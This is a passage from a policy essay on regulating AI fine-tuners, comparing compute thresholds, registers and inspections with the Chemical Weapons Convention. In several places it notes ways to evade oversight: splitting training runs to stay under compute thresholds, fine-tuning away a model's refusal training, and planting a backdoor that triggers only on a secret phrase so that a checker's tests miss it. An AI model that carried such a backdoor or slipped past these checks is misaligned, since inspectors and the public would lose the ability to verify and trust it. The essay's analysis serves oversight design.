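A data centre is the closest physical equivalent to a chemical plant, but even large training runs are becoming less tied to one place. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters by linking computers on different continents. Ansari also cites a calculation that someone could in theory disguise the training of BLOOM, a large open model, as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP each.

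The developer is probably the best unit to register, because somebody has to sign the form and answer questions about it. Officials could then check particular models, much as OPCW inspectors focus on particular plants within a declared site.

### How far fine-tuning falls below the thresholds

Take again the firm that fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, which uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

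Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can carry out up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, one chip would do this much arithmetic in about a day, and eight, which the firm could rent, would take about three hours.

Even strict proposals would not cover such a job. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) suggests counting fine-tuning towards a legal threshold only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original model's training compute. The table compares these figures with current law, assuming the original model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

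| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Multiple of the firm's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' threshold for monitoring | 10²² | About 240 |
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | About 2,400 |
| 15 per cent of the original compute | 9.5 × 10²³ | About 22,500 |
| EU guideline for modifiers, one-third of the original compute | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 50,000 |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | About 2.4 million |

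The high thresholds are partly deliberate. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP at around $100 million. Fifteen per cent of that would be about $15 million, so only large organisations would have to report. Scher and colleagues want to prevent AI that far exceeds human abilities, and three hours of training on eight chips is unlikely to produce it.

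A government could lower the threshold to 10¹⁹ FLOP to cover the firm, but that would also cover anyone who fine-tuned a small model of 8 billion parameters on about 210 million tokens, which could include students and hobbyists. No obvious threshold would cover most risky fine-tuners and leave out most harmless ones.

The Convention's exclusions are easier to copy. Just as firms that only blend a Schedule 3 chemical don't have to declare it, firms that use a model without changing it could stay off an AI register. The register could also exempt narrow tools such as spell checkers, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge their broad definition of AI might cover. But the line between using and changing a model is less clear than the one between blending and making a chemical, because a developer can make a model more capable without training it, by connecting it to other software.

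### Why compute is a weaker guide than tonnage

Tonnage is a crude measure of danger, but it tracks the threat that most worried the negotiators, a state arsenal. An army needs a lot of poison and can use each tonne only once.

Training compute gives a rough idea of how capable a new model might be, although developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. For a fine-tuner it is close to useless, because most of the model's ability comes from the original training, which somebody else did. A hospital that teaches a model to summarise patient notes and a criminal who removes the same model's safeguards might use the same amount of compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons. Someone who fine-tunes it may be able to override that training.

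Copying makes the difference between chemical plants and AI models larger. A chemical plant that escapes declaration can make only a limited amount in a year, and inspectors who find it later can shut it down. Once someone has posted a model's weights online, other people can copy them without limit, and the developer can't recall or repair the copies. Identifying the developer from a register a year later may help the police, but it doesn't remove the model.

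Compute may be a better guide to harm when it measures how much people run a model. A user can get a dangerous answer from one copy on a modest machine, but a cyberattack that uses thousands of copies at once needs many chips, much as a chemical arsenal needs many tonnes of chemicals. Ansari writes that researchers have not yet produced a comprehensive plan for governing this kind of compute.

For fine-tuners, a threshold based on the original model and the type of change would make more sense than one based only on FLOP. Similarly, the Convention sets a lower threshold for PSF chemicals, and American rules, since revoked, set a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data.

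### Forms, random checks and secrets

The short form would also work well for AI. A fine-tuner could name the models it had altered and report its compute in ranges that each span a factor of ten, which would reveal little to competitors. But the figures would be hard to verify. Ansari points out that existing rules in Europe and the United States have relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

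Rented computing offers a partial solution, because the customer and the provider both keep records of the same purchase. A checker could compare the two sets of records, much as OPCW staff compare the figures of two trading partners. This would not work for a firm that owns its chips, because there is no provider whose records could be compared with the firm's own.

Random selection would work too, and a national regulator could give more weight to risk than the OPCW does because it wouldn't have to spread its visits among countries. An international body would have to spread its visits, as the OPCW does. The Convention's cap on visits to each country would suit AI especially badly, since much of the most advanced development takes place in the United States and China. If a country had 2,000 registered developers and the body could make only 20 visits there a year, it would reach 1 per cent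 of them annually.

Trade secrets are harder to protect than in chemistry, because a checker who receives the weights of a private model has the whole product, while an inspector who looks at a reactor does not. Under a form of managed access, the developer could run the checker's tests on its own machines and hand over only the results, though the checker would then need some assurance that it had tested the right model. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar limits at data centres, where inspectors might see enough to rule out an unauthorised training run without learning what customers were working on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes sending inspectors only to the largest clusters, where they could examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone had tampered with remote monitoring.

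An open-weight model has no secret weights to protect, but the training data may still be private, as a hospital's patient notes would be.

### What a checker would look for

AI has no agreed list of forbidden models equivalent to the Schedule 1 chemicals that inspectors look for at an ordinary plant. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An AI inspector would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The contrast is slightly overstated, because most OPCW inspections are at plants whose products have ordinary uses, but those inspectors know which chemicals they are trying to rule out.

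An AI checker could look for four things:

- **Dangerous abilities.** The checker runs a fixed set of tests to see whether the altered model gives more help with, say, a cyberattack than the original did.
- **Missing safeguards.** The checker tries requests that the original model refused.
- **Unexplained training data.** A firm that says it makes a customer-service chatbot should be able to explain a large collection of papers on toxic chemicals.
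- **Unexplained compute.** If a firm paid for 10,000 chip-hours and its declared work used 7,000, it has to account for the other 3,000.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is the closest equivalent to testing for Schedule 1 chemicals, but somebody has to decide what result is too high. Sofi (2026) argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that AI companies should have to submit their tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to assess them. The OPCW has that expertise for chemicals, as Sofi notes, but it can't compel a private company to hand over its results.

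Missing safeguards are easier to detect but harder to interpret, because a toxicology laboratory or a computer security firm may have good reason to want a model that answers questions other models refuse. OPCW inspectors face a similar ambiguity when they find strict containment at a plant that makes potent medicines.

A clean result would also prove less than a clean chemical sample. A developer could train a model to behave dangerously only when it receives a secret phrase that the checker would be unlikely to guess, or the owner could fine-tune the model again the next day.

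Anyone can download an open-weight model, which gives inspectors a large advantage. They could test it without giving notice, travelling or getting the developer's consent, and could automate much of the work. Private fine-tuned models would still require something like a visit.

### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is only an illustration, and its thresholds are assumptions. It depends on an official list of the most capable models, and anyone who modifies a listed model may have to register.

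| Group | Who belongs to it | What they file | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Firms that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | A full filing on each model, with its compute, security measures and test results | Every year |
| Larger fine-tuners | Anyone who spends more than 10²¹ FLOP a year altering listed models | One page a year | Random sample |
| Hosts | Sites that offer more than 1,000 altered versions of listed models | One page a year | Random sample |
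| Everyone else | Smaller fine-tuners and ordinary users | Nothing | Only after evidence of misuse |

Fine-tuners would add up their work over the year, as a chemical site adds up its organic chemicals. The firm in the earlier example would have to register after 24 such jobs. The threshold could be ten times lower for anyone who removes safeguards or trains on specialised chemical, biological or hacking data, just as the Convention sets a lower threshold for PSF chemicals. The firm would then have to register after three jobs of that kind.

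A fine-tuner's page would give:

- its name, address and a contact;
- the listed models it altered, and roughly how many versions it made;
- its total compute, in a broad range;
- the main uses, chosen from a list of codes;
- whether anyone can download the results;
- whether it removed safeguards or used the specialised data.

A host would give the number of altered versions it stores for each listed model, and their downloads, both in ranges.

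Suppose 5,000 fine-tuners and hosts registered and officials made 140 checks a year, about as many as the OPCW made at OCPFs in 2024. If every registrant were equally likely to be checked, each would have a 2.8 per cent chance of a check in a given year and about a 25 per cent chance over ten years (1 − 0.972¹⁰). A violator's chance of being caught would be lower, because some checks would miss the violation.

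Ten years is also a long time in AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so a model might be obsolete long before anyone checked its developer. Officials would need to make 1,250 checks to give every registrant a 25 per cent chance of a check within a year. That would be expensive if each check required a visit, but automated tests of published models may be practical.

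Weighting the checks towards higher-risk registrants would help. If 500 registrants said they had removed safeguards or used specialised data, officials could give them half of the 140 checks. Each would then face a 14 per cent chance of a check each year, and each of the other 4,500 would face a chance of about 1.6 per cent. But a firm could then lower its chance of being checked by answering falsely, so false answers would need their own penalty.

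### Objections to a register

Small firms would bear much of the burden. Williams and colleagues note that fine-tuners range from individuals to large corporations, that their number is likely to grow, and that regulation can burden the small ones disproportionately. A fine-tuner may also know too little about the original model to judge the risks of changing it. A one-page form would avoid some of these problems because it requires only facts the firm already has. Fine-tuners would still need time to work out whether the duty applied to them, and chemical firms have had plenty of trouble with a form about as short.

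Evasion is the more serious problem, because someone who removes a model's safeguards to sell it to criminals won't register. The United States made a similar argument in 2001, when it rejected a proposed system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, the American ambassador said that a cheat could still hide significant work in "legitimately undeclared facilities".

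Cheating the chemical system at least requires paying for a secret plant, but a fine-tuner can stay unregistered at almost no cost. Baker et al. and Wasil et al. both recommend protecting informants, who might expose a secret project in a large company, but a person who works alone has no colleagues to report the work.

Registration could still serve useful purposes other than catching criminals. From the people who do comply, officials would learn whom to warn about a newly discovered flaw in a popular model, and would get some idea of how many firms depend on it.

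A list of developers could cause harm if it leaked. Thieves would learn which firms held valuable models, and a list of models without safeguards would help people looking for one. Officials could keep the answers about safeguards confidential and publish only the names of firms, as New York plans to do with its large developers. The register would reveal less about models already on a public website, though it would still make them easier to find.

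Andersson Sundén and colleagues also doubt that an inspectorate could pay inspectors enough. They put inspectors' salaries at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. They add that the OPCW already loses experienced staff because it limits how long people can work there, usually to seven years.

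For a small scheme, the gap may be affordable. OPCW inspections of ordinary plants take about eight inspector days each, so 140 similar checks would take 1,120 days, or about a year's work for six people. Six engineers at $500,000 each would cost $3 million a year. Even at $3 million each, they would cost $18 million, about half of what the OPCW spends on verification. These figures leave out the cost of designing the tests and supervising the staff. Colleagues might also resent the high pay of a few specialists, and checks on the largest developers would need more people.

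Rules could also go out of date quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that AI develops faster than diplomacy and that companies might gain too much influence over an institution meant to regulate them. Like the Convention, an AI treaty could combine a broad ban with specific lists that a technical body could update. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the compute threshold when a model matches the performance of earlier ones with less compute. These experts would probably have to come from industry or work closely with it, which would make undue influence harder to avoid.

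### Hosts and compute providers

Many of these problems arise because fine-tuners are numerous and hard to find. A government could instead put most of the duties on the businesses that fine-tuners rely on, which are fewer and easier to find.

A large hosting site already tracks how many altered models it stores and how often people download them. It could report the totals, test the most popular versions and remove those that break the rules. It could also ask developers which model they started from. This would give officials a much better count than thousands of separate forms. But people could move to a less cooperative site or share files privately, and removing a model wouldn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

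Companies that rent out computing power also have useful records. According to Ansari, they already collect data on which chips each customer uses and for how long, and software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy. Those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested whether the software works when customers try to disguise what they are doing.

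Providers could report customers whose training exceeded a set amount of computation. On the same assumptions as before, reaching the illustrative threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would take about 560 chip-hours on H100s, which a provider could easily count. The three-hour job on eight chips would be much harder to pick out because it would look like many other small jobs. Customers could also split larger jobs among several providers or buy their own chips. Closer monitoring would catch more of these cases but would intrude on the privacy of many people who had done nothing wrong.

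Another option is to make the original developer responsible for reducing the risk from later changes. Williams and colleagues expect that such rules will be necessary, and would add targeted duties for fine-tuners only if they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A company that keeps its weights private and sells fine-tuning as a service can restrict what customers change, but one that has released its weights has far less control, so it has to do most of its testing before the release.

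Regulating small fine-tuners through duties on hosts and providers looks more practical than registering each one. It is also closer to the chemical system, because a hosting company or data centre has an address, a business to protect and records that an inspector can examine.

### Would the United States and China accept inspections?

The Convention shows that China and the United States can both accept foreign inspectors at their civilian plants, even though China initially worried about challenge inspections and the American chemical industry worried about trade secrets.

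They accepted these inspections on favourable terms, including managed access and the cap on visits. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it bars samples from leaving the country for analysis.

The American decision on biology in 2001 suggests that governments might resist registering AI developers. Belfield writes that the American pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against biological inspections in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have at least as much to fear, since a thief can copy a model in full. Both governments also see advanced AI as a source of economic and military strength. By the time they joined the Convention, they had agreed to give up chemical weapons, and the inspections helped to enforce that decision, but they have made no similar decision about AI.

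Scher and colleagues try to make their draft agreement acceptable by giving the United States and China control of it. The two countries would be the first members of its executive council, which would approve challenge inspections and act by consensus. Under that wording, either country could apparently block an inspection of itself, a power the Convention gives no state. A veto might persuade both countries to join, but it would weaken the inspections where they mattered most. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each country's own efforts to check on the other, for example with satellites.

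Actual talks are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could help the two governments avoid misunderstandings, but declaring data centres or admitting inspectors would go much further. Nuclear inspections also took time to develop. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.
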